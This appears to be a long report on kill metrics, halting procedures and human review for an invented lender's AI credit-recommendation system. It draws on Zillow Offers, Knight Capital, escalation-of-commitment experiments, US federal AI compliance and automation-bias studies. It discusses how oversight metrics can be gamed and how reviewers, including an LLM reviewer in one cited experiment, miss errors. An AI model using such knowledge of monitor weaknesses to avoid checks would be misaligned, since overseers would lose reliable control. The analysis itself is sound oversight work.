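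Each additional group also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. One bad week in one group should therefore trigger a review, and only a repeated result should trigger a halt. The halt can apply to that group alone, with officers returning to the 45-minute review for its files.

### Metrics that staff can game

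Officers can lower their average review time by reading faster, by checking less, or by closing the file on the screen and finishing the work afterwards. The blind re-review should catch some of the careless checking. It won't reveal work done after the file is closed, but payroll records can. At a recorded average of 20 minutes, 400 reviews take about 133 hours, so if the lender still pays for 200 hours of reviewing, the true average is 30 minutes.

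Error counts can also be manipulated. A manager who wants the project to continue could reclassify a serious error as minor, or leave difficult files out of the sample. The written definition that Gate 1 requires makes reclassifying harder. Software should pick the files, and any file that misses the re-review deadline should count as an error until someone re-reviews it. Nobody whose bonus or project depends on the figures should supply them.

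An unusually good result also needs checking. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of three weeks in a row without an error is about 1 in 430. More likely, the system has improved or the re-reviewers have started to see its recommendations before they decide.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow, 2021). It had written down the value of its unsold houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter.

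The business depended on one assumption, that Zillow could forecast house prices three to six months ahead. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors on that day's earnings call that Zillow had set an accompanying target and publicly held itself to it. The average return on a house was to stay within 200 basis points of breaking even, or 2% of the sale price either way.

In the third quarter of 2020, Zillow lost an average of 90 basis points per house, which was well within the range, but its next results fell far outside it.

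| Quarter | Houses bought | Houses sold | Average return before interest (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 1,789 | 923 | +668 |
| Q1 2021 | 1,856 | 1,965 | +549 |
| Q2 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 | +576 |
| Q3 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 | +237 |
| Q4 2021, company forecast | | | −500 to −700 |

In February 2021, Zillow told shareholders that its home-buying division had beaten expectations mainly because prices had risen more than expected. It gave the same explanation in May for the first quarter. The forecasts were already wrong by a wide margin, but the error was profitable. Allen Parker, the finance chief, later said on an earnings call that the company had chosen to buy faster after that strong first quarter, while its forecasts were not keeping up with prices. By August, Inman (2021) reported that Zillow was on course to buy 5,000 houses a month. Price growth then slowed, and Zillow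 found that it had agreed to pay more for houses than it could expect to recover.

The return on sold houses was a late indicator. According to Zillow's third-quarter accounts, the houses it sold that quarter still made an average of $7,081 after interest. Zillow had held them for an average of 74 days, so the figure mostly reflected purchases from the spring and early summer. The losses were in the houses it had not yet sold. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the quarter and sold 3,032, and by the end of September it owned 9,790. The write-down on those averaged about $31,000 per house.

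Zillow might have caught the problem sooner if it had held a review whenever a quarter's results fell above or below its own target range. The February results would have triggered one, when the company had 1,531 houses in stock at the end of the previous quarter. A rule requiring two consecutive quarters outside the range would have triggered a review in May. Zillow bought another 13,485 houses in the second and third quarters.

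The other option was an early indicator. Every week, Zillow could have compared what it paid for its unsold houses with recent sale prices of similar houses nearby, and stopped signing new contracts if the expected loss exceeded 2%. The comparison would have had to use actual sales because the company's own forecasts were in doubt. The third-quarter write-down was about 7% of what the inventory had cost. Quarterly accounts don't show when the loss passed 2%, so nobody outside the company can say how many purchases this rule would have prevented.

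Some of this is hindsight. Barton says the range existed from the start, but large profits are much easier to treat as a warning after losses have followed. With a halt in February, Zillow would have given up two profitable quarters, and its managers could reasonably have thought that the pandemic had caused a one-off jump in prices. A review with a temporary cap on purchases is easier to defend, although the review might have concluded that Zillow should buy more.

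Fortune (2021) points to a possible outside signal in the annual growth in the number of sales of houses priced between $250,000 and $500,000, which peaked at 48% in May 2021 and later fell to about 3%. But the May figure measures growth from spring 2020, when the pandemic had frozen much of the market, and anyone who searches through housing statistics afterwards will probably find one that turned early enough to have served as a warning.

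Barton also had reasons to blame volatile prices rather than the decision to buy faster. He mentioned other problems, including a shortage of renovation workers and the roughly 90% of serious sellers who turned down Zillow's offers. He said the company could fix its forecasts in most markets, but growing to a profitable size would put too much capital at risk. In its next annual results, Zillow said it was "even more confident" that closing had been right. Fortune (2022) reported that the whole company lost $528 million in 2021.

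### The lender's kill metrics

The lender can now set the thresholds that its brief left open. It uses a two-sided trigger, based on Zillow's experience, and it doesn't use defaults to trigger a halt because they arrive too late.

| What the lender watches | Source, and who supplies it | Review trigger | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors, 10% stage | Blind re-review of 40 files a week; internal audit | None | 5 errors in 40 files, 6 in 80, 7 in 120, or 9 at any time |
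| Serious errors, full use | Blind re-review of 100 random files a week; internal audit | Running score of 4, or three weeks with no errors | Running score of 7 |
| Serious errors in unfamiliar trades | 30 files a week from those trades; internal audit | 3 errors in a week | 3 errors or more two weeks in a row, for those trades only |
| Average review time over four weeks | Software log, checked against paid hours; finance director | Above 20 minutes | Above 25 minutes at the end of the 10% stage or on a cancellation date |
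| Mix of applications | Application database; head of credit risk | A trade's share has doubled since testing | None |
| Defaults after 12 months | Loan accounts; finance director | Higher than for loans approved before the system | None |

The decision owner should sign these thresholds before the system processes its first live file. If the vendor changes the model, or the lender restarts the system after a halt, the running score resets to zero, because the earlier files no longer show how the system in use performs.

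## Making sure a halt is carried out

When the lender's running score reaches 7, the system stays in use until somebody takes its recommendations off the officers' screens. Meanwhile, 400 new applications arrive every week. The person with the power to remove the recommendations may also have asked for the system.

### Why people carry on after bad news

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive investing research money in one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. They then heard that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a second sum between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and then received bad news gave it the most, about 65% of the new money.

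Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Singer and Singer (1986) used the same combination of personal choice and bad news and found no escalation. Their 96 participants gave the failing division an average of 46%. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one later attempt with mixed results and one that failed. The 365 people in the failed attempt, by Białek and colleagues in 2021, invested more in the more promising projects.

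Schmidt's experiment with business people did find more commitment among those who had chosen the product themselves. The effect probably depends on the setting, and an organisation can't assume that every manager will escalate their commitment. But it doesn't know in advance which ones will, so it needs a halt that works even if the person in charge is reluctant to stop.

The reluctance may come from early optimism rather than from having made the first decision. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) varied how involved managers were in launching a product and how favourable their first impression of it was. Managers escalated their commitment even when they hadn't made the launch decision, mainly because they held on to their early optimism and gave too little weight to the bad results that followed. A replacement who starts by reading the original business case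 could therefore make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. It would be safer to show a new decider the current figures first.

### Remedies tested in experiments

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of weakening commitment to a losing course, and three of them worked. Two were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decider and judging people by how they decided rather than by the outcome. The third, which is how a kill metric works, was setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the venture missed them.

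*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reported less encouraging results from a test of five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to stop a failing new product. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking the executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Committing them to a rule that was already fixed worked much better, and bringing in a new person to make the stopping decision worked slightly better still. Some bias remained under every remedy.

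The two results conflict only if all targets set in advance count as the same remedy. A manager who is optimistic at launch may choose a rule so lenient that bad results never trigger it, or feel free to reinterpret a rule that nobody else imposed. Experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2024, with 208 participants, fit this explanation. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, summarise them as showing that people escalated most over goals they had set themselves, less over goals that others assigned, and least over goals they inherited. The choice of measure may matter too. In experiments like Staw's, participants decide how to divide money, and a remedy could reduce how much they invest without persuading them to stop.

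The lender's brief let the chief credit officer set the thresholds. On this evidence, the board's risk committee should set them, only the committee should be able to change them, and the chief credit officer should sign to accept them. Someone with no stake in the system should order the halt.

Two papers question the advice to replace the decider. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, by Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, tested advice drawn mainly from student experiments. The test took place in a working organisation and found only conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) question replacing the decider for "real options", projects in which a small first investment buys the chance to decide on a larger one later. The lender's four gates resemble a real option, so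 the case for a new decider is weaker at those gates than after full use begins. A new decider also knows less about the system, but this matters little if the rule only requires reading a number.

How managers receive bad news can also affect whether they halt a project. *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action* (Behrens and Ernst, 2014) reports an experiment with 137 research and development managers, in which visual decision aids and advice from a consultant each made managers less likely to keep funding a failing project. Using both had the strongest effect, and the combination worked better before the product reached the market than afterwards. In Schmidt's experiment, by contrast, a more prestigious source of information made no difference, possibly because Schmidt's sources supplied figures, whereas a consultant tells managers what to do about them. The lender can try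 both remedies with little effort by sending the risk committee a chart of the running score with the halting line, and one sentence from the independent reviewer recommending whether to halt.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

A manager's previous mistake can influence the next decision. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked 126 managers to judge an airbag sensor at the last gate before its launch. The fictional company had spent €15.68 million on it and needed another €3 million to launch it. The forecast profit was €250,000 a year, half of what top management required, and the sales and market share forecasts also fell short. At that profit, recovering the launch cost alone would take 12 years.

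Before deciding whether to fund the airbag sensor, each manager read about an earlier brake sensor. Half learned that they had recommended launching it and it had failed. The others learned that they had advised against launching it and a competitor had succeeded with a similar product. Those who had missed a success were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

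The effect is fairly small. Every group in the experiment had an earlier failure, so the results can't show whether missing a success made managers bolder or backing a failure made them more careful. In a second experiment, with 176 managers, Nickel and colleagues found that the effect depended on personality. Missing a success increased escalation among managers who focus strongly on achieving gains, because they expected to regret dropping another good project.

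If this holds outside the laboratory, a person who orders a needless halt may hesitate the next time, and the lender's threshold formula doesn't account for that harm. Before the system starts, the lender should tell its staff that a sound system has about a 7% chance of triggering a needless halt over the 75 weeks. After a false alarm, the risk committee should ask whether the person followed the rule, not whether the system turned out to be sound.

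X, the Alphabet laboratory with the "kill signals", also tries to make stopping less painful. In Xconomy's *Moonshots, Tough Tech, and Not Falling in Love With Your Robot* (2018), Hans Brøndmo, then X's head of robotics, says that when a project ends because it met its stopping conditions, its members get a bonus, a vacation and the chance to present their findings to the whole company.

The rewards resemble Simonson and Staw's remedy of making failure less threatening. But X's teams help write their own stopping rules, an approach that did little to help the executives in the 1997 experiments. Brøndmo was describing his own employer, and he gives no figures for how often teams stop on time. A bonus could also tempt people to propose weak projects or abandon good ones. An ordinary lender can get much of the benefit by making sure nobody's pay or promotion depends on the system staying in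 use.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff need to know how to halt a system, as well as be willing to. Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It used software, though not AI, to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the software malfunctioned, and the company lost more than $460 million.

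The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signalled to this program when an order had been filled, but had not retested the program afterwards.

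When the market opened, the old program failed to detect that it had already filled 212 small customer orders and kept sending more orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares.

Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not linked it to anything that would block orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them.

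Engineers then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old program on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

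### Who orders the halt, how fast and by what means

One named person should be able to order a halt alone, with a deputy to act when that person is absent. Requiring a second signature or a meeting lets a reluctant colleague delay the halt. At the lender, this person could be the head of compliance, who did not propose the system and doesn't benefit from the savings. Internal audit would send the weekly count to the head of compliance and the risk committee at the same time, so that neither could ignore it without the other knowing.

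Some failures need a response before the next weekly count. If the system suddenly recommends approving every application, the manager on duty should be able to suspend it for one working day without asking anyone. The head of compliance has that day to confirm the halt or end it.

How fast a halt must be depends on how quickly the harm grows. Knight's loss averaged more than $10 million a minute during the malfunction, so a person reading a screen was too slow and Knight needed an automatic cut-off. If the lender's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, officers receive about 2.4 extra seriously wrong recommendations per working day. If they act on half of those, and each error costs the $3,000 assumed for the thresholds, each day of delay costs about $3,600. The lender can afford to let a person order the halt, as long as it happens within a day.

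The halt mechanism should be simple enough for the duty manager to use. A switch in the lender's own software that hides the recommendation would be enough, and would work even if the vendor couldn't be reached. The Office of Management and Budget similarly asks US agencies to have, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Switching back to an older version of the model is a riskier way to halt, as Knight's engineers found when they did the same with their code. Staff should do that only if they have tested the older version recently.

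Officers may already have seen the recommendation in their open files before it is hidden. An officer who has seen it can't forget it, so a colleague should take over those files and start again.

The system itself can continue in silent running, because the lender will need the results to decide whether to restart.

### A halt needs spare staff

The lender's fallback is the 45-minute review. Suppose the finance director has already cut officer time from 300 hours a week to the 133 needed with the system. Officers could handle only about 178 files a week by hand, and the backlog would grow by 222 a week. After two weeks, 444 files would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait about two and a half weeks before an officer opened their file.

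Restarting the system would not clear that backlog. At 20 minutes a file, 133 hours a week are only just enough for the 400 new applications. The 444 old ones would need another 148 hours, which would cost about $8,900 at the normal hourly rate.

| Officer hours available each week | Files reviewed by hand | Backlog after two weeks | Weekly cost of the spare hours if idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 178 | 444 | $0 |
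| 217 | 289 | 222 | $5,000 |
| 300 | 400 | 0 | $10,000 |

Keeping the full team idle would cost $10,000 a week, which is everything the system saves. The spare officers therefore need useful work that can wait, such as checking existing borrowers' accounts. The lender can count their time as a saving in the business case only if it would have paid for that work anyway.

A weak fallback also makes halting harder to justify. In the lender's threshold calculation, a needless two-week halt cost $20,000, the price of the missing officer hours. If the lender can't find those hours and each of the 444 delayed applications costs it $200 in lost business, the same halt costs nearly $89,000. Halting would then make sense only if the chance of a real failure were above 33%, up from 10%. If the chance were 20%, managers could reasonably keep the system running, but only because somebody had cut the staff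 too far.

If staff stopped the blind re-review, the 75 hours a week they spend on it would cover another 100 files, but the backlog would still grow by 122 a week, and the lender could no longer find out whether the system was safe to restart. A narrower halt is often a better way to save hours. If only the unfamiliar trades have a problem, and they make up 10% of applications, reviewing those 40 files by hand takes about 17 extra hours a week.

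Officers may also get out of practice at manual review. If the whole team worked without the system for one day every quarter, 80 files would take about 33 extra hours and cost $2,000. The lender would learn whether the switch works, whether the spare officers are available, and whether a manual review still takes 45 minutes.

### Decisions already made, and the way back

Halting stops new errors, but the lender will already have acted on some earlier ones. To decide how far back to look, it can start from the last week in which the running score was zero, the usual estimate of when the error rate changed. In the earlier illustration, the score was zero in week 3 and reached 7 in week 6, so the suspect period is weeks 4 to 6, which cover 1,200 files.

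Staff have already re-reviewed 300 of those files and found 16 serious errors. At the same rate, the other 900 would contain about 48. Re-reviewing all 900 would take 675 hours and cost $40,500, at a time when officers are already short of hours, so the order matters:

1. Approved loans that the lender has not yet paid out, because it may still be able to prevent a loss. Counsel should first confirm that the lender isn't already bound to pay.
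2. Refused applications, because the firm may still need the money.
3. Loans already paid out, where the lender can usually do little except watch the account more closely.

Staff can leave the files where the officer rejected the recommendation until after all of these. If the 16 errors share a feature, such as the same trade, staff should start by looking for that feature in the other files.

The lender also has to tell its officers about the halt at once, and tell applicants if their answers will be late. If a re-review overturns a refusal, the lender should contact the applicant rather than wait for a complaint. It also has to tell the vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault, and some laws, such as the EU AI Act, can require it to inform the authorities.

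Restarting the system should be harder than halting it, because after two weeks of backlog staff will want it back. The head of compliance can halt the system alone, but only the risk committee should restart it. If staff find and fix a fault in the model, the new version has to pass the earlier tests. If they find nothing wrong, the halt may have been a false alarm. The lender can then apply Wald's sequential test to new files from silent running, and restart the system when the count reaches the level for accepting the 2% rate. For a sound system, that takes a little under two weeks on average.

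The investigation should look beyond the immediate fault. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

A halt also needs an end date, or the lender could go on paying for a system that nobody uses. The full instructions fit on one page:

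| Part of the halt | The lender's instruction |
|---|---|
| Who may order it | Head of compliance or a named deputy, alone; the duty manager for one working day |
| How fast | Within one working day of internal audit's count |
| Technical means | A switch in the lender's own software hides the recommendation; silent running continues |
| Fallback | The 45-minute review, with 167 officer hours recalled from other work |
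| Whom to tell | Officers and the risk committee the same day; the vendor; applicants facing a delay; authorities where the law requires it |
| Decisions already made | Re-review from the last week with a score of zero: unpaid approvals, then refusals, then paid loans |
| Restart | Risk committee approves after new test results |
| No restart within eight weeks | The lender cancels at the next date the contract allows |

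### The US federal deadline of April 2026

The US government has tried something similar on a much larger scale. From 3 April 2026, federal agencies had to stop any high-impact use of AI that did not meet the minimum practices. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies did halt AI uses. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot.

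Other agencies reclassified uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a use also removes the duty to halt it, and agencies have the strongest reason to reclassify when a deadline is close. Anyone checking whether such a rule works should count reclassifications as well as halts, and read the reasons for each.

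Several agencies kept using systems with gaps in their paperwork. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review and monitoring protocols were unfinished. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement.

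The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories, so the public could not check whether they had met the deadline. Homeland Security's uses of AI include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

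Waivers were the official way to keep a system running without one of the required practices, but agencies hardly used them. An agency that grants or revokes a waiver must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, with its reasons and evidence, and publish a summary. FedScoop found a waiver at the Department of Energy that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver. Because waivers must be renewed every year, agencies have a reason to reclassify a system as not high-impact instead.

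## Whether human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch

A halt limits how many bad recommendations build up, but each one still reaches a credit officer first. The invented lender's threshold calculation assumed that officers would reject half of the seriously wrong recommendations. Nobody had measured that rate, although the case for using the system at all depends on it.

### What a reviewer of single cases needs

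*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is practical at that moment. The framework draws on earlier research and a 2025 seminar. The paper applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but does not test whether it reduces errors.

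For someone reviewing one case at a time, this comes down to five conditions:

| Condition | What it means for a credit officer | How the lender can check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge beyond the AI output | The officer can open the applicant's accounts and knows the trade | Log whether the officer opened the accounts before deciding |
| Time | The officer can read them before the next file is due | Time officers on old files |
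| Authority | The officer's decision replaces the recommendation | Overrule a test file and see which answer the software issues |
| No penalty | Overruling costs the officer no pay, ranking or extra paperwork | Read the bonus rules and compare the steps for agreeing and overruling |
| Intention to check | The officer expects some recommendations to be wrong | Plant errors and count how many the officer finds |

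Reviewers can have formal authority but no power to block an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that when a review is only advisory, the software can still carry out an action after its rejection has been recorded.

Penalties are often unintentional. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A 20-minute target would have this effect at the lender, because an officer who spends 50 minutes on a doubtful file falls behind colleagues who approve such files quickly. Leaving overruled files out of each officer's average would remove part of that penalty.

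### What 41 policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 laws, bills and official documents with research on how people perform. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, rely on human discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information.

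Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. When US judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand an algorithm can also make them trust its wrong answers more.

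In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the research in Green's article concerns risk scores and other predictions, not language models.

Green concludes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of human review works. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it. A company could apply the same rule at a review gate.

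### Lending and hiring professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that closely resembles the lender's situation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each professional chose which applicant to lend to or hire from each of 12 pairs.

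The applicants were members of the public who had already done the relevant task, either deciding how much of a loan to pay back or adding up numbers for five minutes. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

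Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The grades still changed which candidates participants chose. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and participants favoured men instead with the generic system. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians.

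Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An organisation can evidently suffer from both, since these professionals ignored much of the useful advice and some of the bias still affected their decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

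Participants had only a few euros at stake. They saw six facts about each applicant and could not examine any accounts. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they have little information besides the AI's grade. An officer with a full file and enough time to read it might do better.

### When the AI is usually right

Automation bias can be much stronger when people have come to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

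| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated and far less reliable than a hospital would accept, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary practice. The lender's officers would see about 98 sound recommendations in every 100, which gives them even more reason to stop checking.

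In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

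Those models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and recent work suggesting that physicians gain more if they are trained in AI or use it in a collaborative workflow. Its own simulation also found signs of over-reliance.

Reviewers still have the most difficulty when the AI's output is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no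 advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that tested ways of helping people judge AI output they knew was usually, but not always, right. The studies found that giving useful help is not straightforward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organisation can change at least the interface and the accountability.

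*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The lender can use findings about radiologists or students to identify possible problems, but not to estimate what share of errors its own officers will catch.

The problem may be worse for AI agents, which take many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and need to supervise it while it runs. The lender's system makes one recommendation per file, so an officer can at least check that recommendation against the accounts.

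### Where review helped

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably works well here because the doctor correcting the note was in the room and remembers what the patient said. Doctors found omissions harder to spot, because nothing on the page shows that a sentence is missing. In simulations of AI-drafted notes, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

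*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care in which researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's content into their own notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring because it makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a mistake.

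A credit officer is in a weaker position to catch errors than a doctor correcting a note, because the officer may know nothing about the applicant except what is in the file. If the officer reads only a summary of the file that comes with the recommendation, they have no independent knowledge to check the recommendation against.

### Measuring review

Reviewers can reject a normal-looking share of recommendations and still review poorly. Many organisations start by measuring this share, called the override rate, and some guidance on meaningful oversight treats a very low rate as a sign that people are approving everything.

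At a 2% error rate, perfect officers would overrule 8 of the lender's 400 recommendations a week. Suppose instead that officers catch only 60% of the errors, or 4.8 a week, and wrongly overrule 1% of the sound recommendations, or 3.9 a week. They would overrule almost nine in total, close to the perfect officers' eight, but they would miss about three serious errors a week and introduce about four new ones. Their final decisions would be seriously wrong in 1.8% of cases, hardly better than the system's 2% without review.

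A target for overrides would make this worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. An override rate of zero is still a useful warning. An officer who handles 100 files a week should receive about 20 seriously wrong recommendations in ten weeks, and one who does the job properly would very probably overrule at least one.

Time per file is another partial measure. An officer who closes a file in two minutes can't have read the accounts, but one who takes 20 minutes may have been doing something else. Logging which documents the officer opened is more informative.

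*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer was a language model, not a person. The reviewer checked briefs written by another model, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client.

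Across the whole experiment, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. All 16 errors it missed were in reviews where it never looked at such a line. People will probably do worse, because a tired officer can open the accounts and still miss the problem. But the result is a good reason to tell officers the error rate from the lender's own tests rather than the one the vendor gives.

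A lender can plant errors to measure directly what share of them its officers catch. Staff choose old files in which the right answer is clear, attach wrong recommendations to them and put them in the officers' queue. Officers should know that the lender does this but not which files it has altered. The software must stop any resulting decision from reaching a real applicant.

The test also needs sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) shows why, again with AI reviewers. Its test set had 65 planted defects and 69 changes with no planted defect. Different models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached the review stage. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 other changes, and the models that caught the most defects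 rejected the most of these changes. Most of the objections named real weaknesses, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

The lender's weekly blind re-review already provides sound files, so staff don't have to prepare any specially if they compare the re-review result with both the recommendation and the officer's decision.

### The lender's test

Suppose the lender plants five errors a week during the ten weeks when 10% of live files go through the system. The officers catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. Reading the planted files takes about 17 officer hours and costs $1,000.

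At a 60% catch rate, a 2% error rate in the recommendations falls only to about 0.8% in the decisions. In full use, officers would miss about 3.2 serious errors a week, or 240 over the 75 weeks. Because the catch rate is estimated from only 50 planted errors, its 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The error rate after review could therefore be from about 0.6% to 1.1%, not counting any sound recommendations that officers wrongly overrule.

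The lender should compare the 0.8% with the rate of serious errors its officers make without the system, which the trial on past files will have measured. If that rate is only 0.5%, the system makes lending decisions worse, even with a person checking every one.

The halting rule hardly changes if officers act on 40% of the wrong recommendations instead of half. Missing a failure then costs $144,000 instead of $180,000, so the probability at which the lender should halt rises from 10% to about 12%. Five errors in 100 files are still enough to reach it.

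The catch rate in normal work may well be lower than 60%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, and that test items with known answers can change how common they think it is. Officers now see only 40 live files a week, so with five planted errors about one file in eight is seriously wrong. In full use, five planted errors a week would raise the error rate that officers see only from 2% to about 3%, so the lender should repeat the test then.

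Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, a risk that *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges in its own experiment. The lender can check this against the blind re-review, which should find about two real errors a week in its 100 files. After 25 weeks, the re-review should have found about 50, and the lender could count how many of them the officers had caught.

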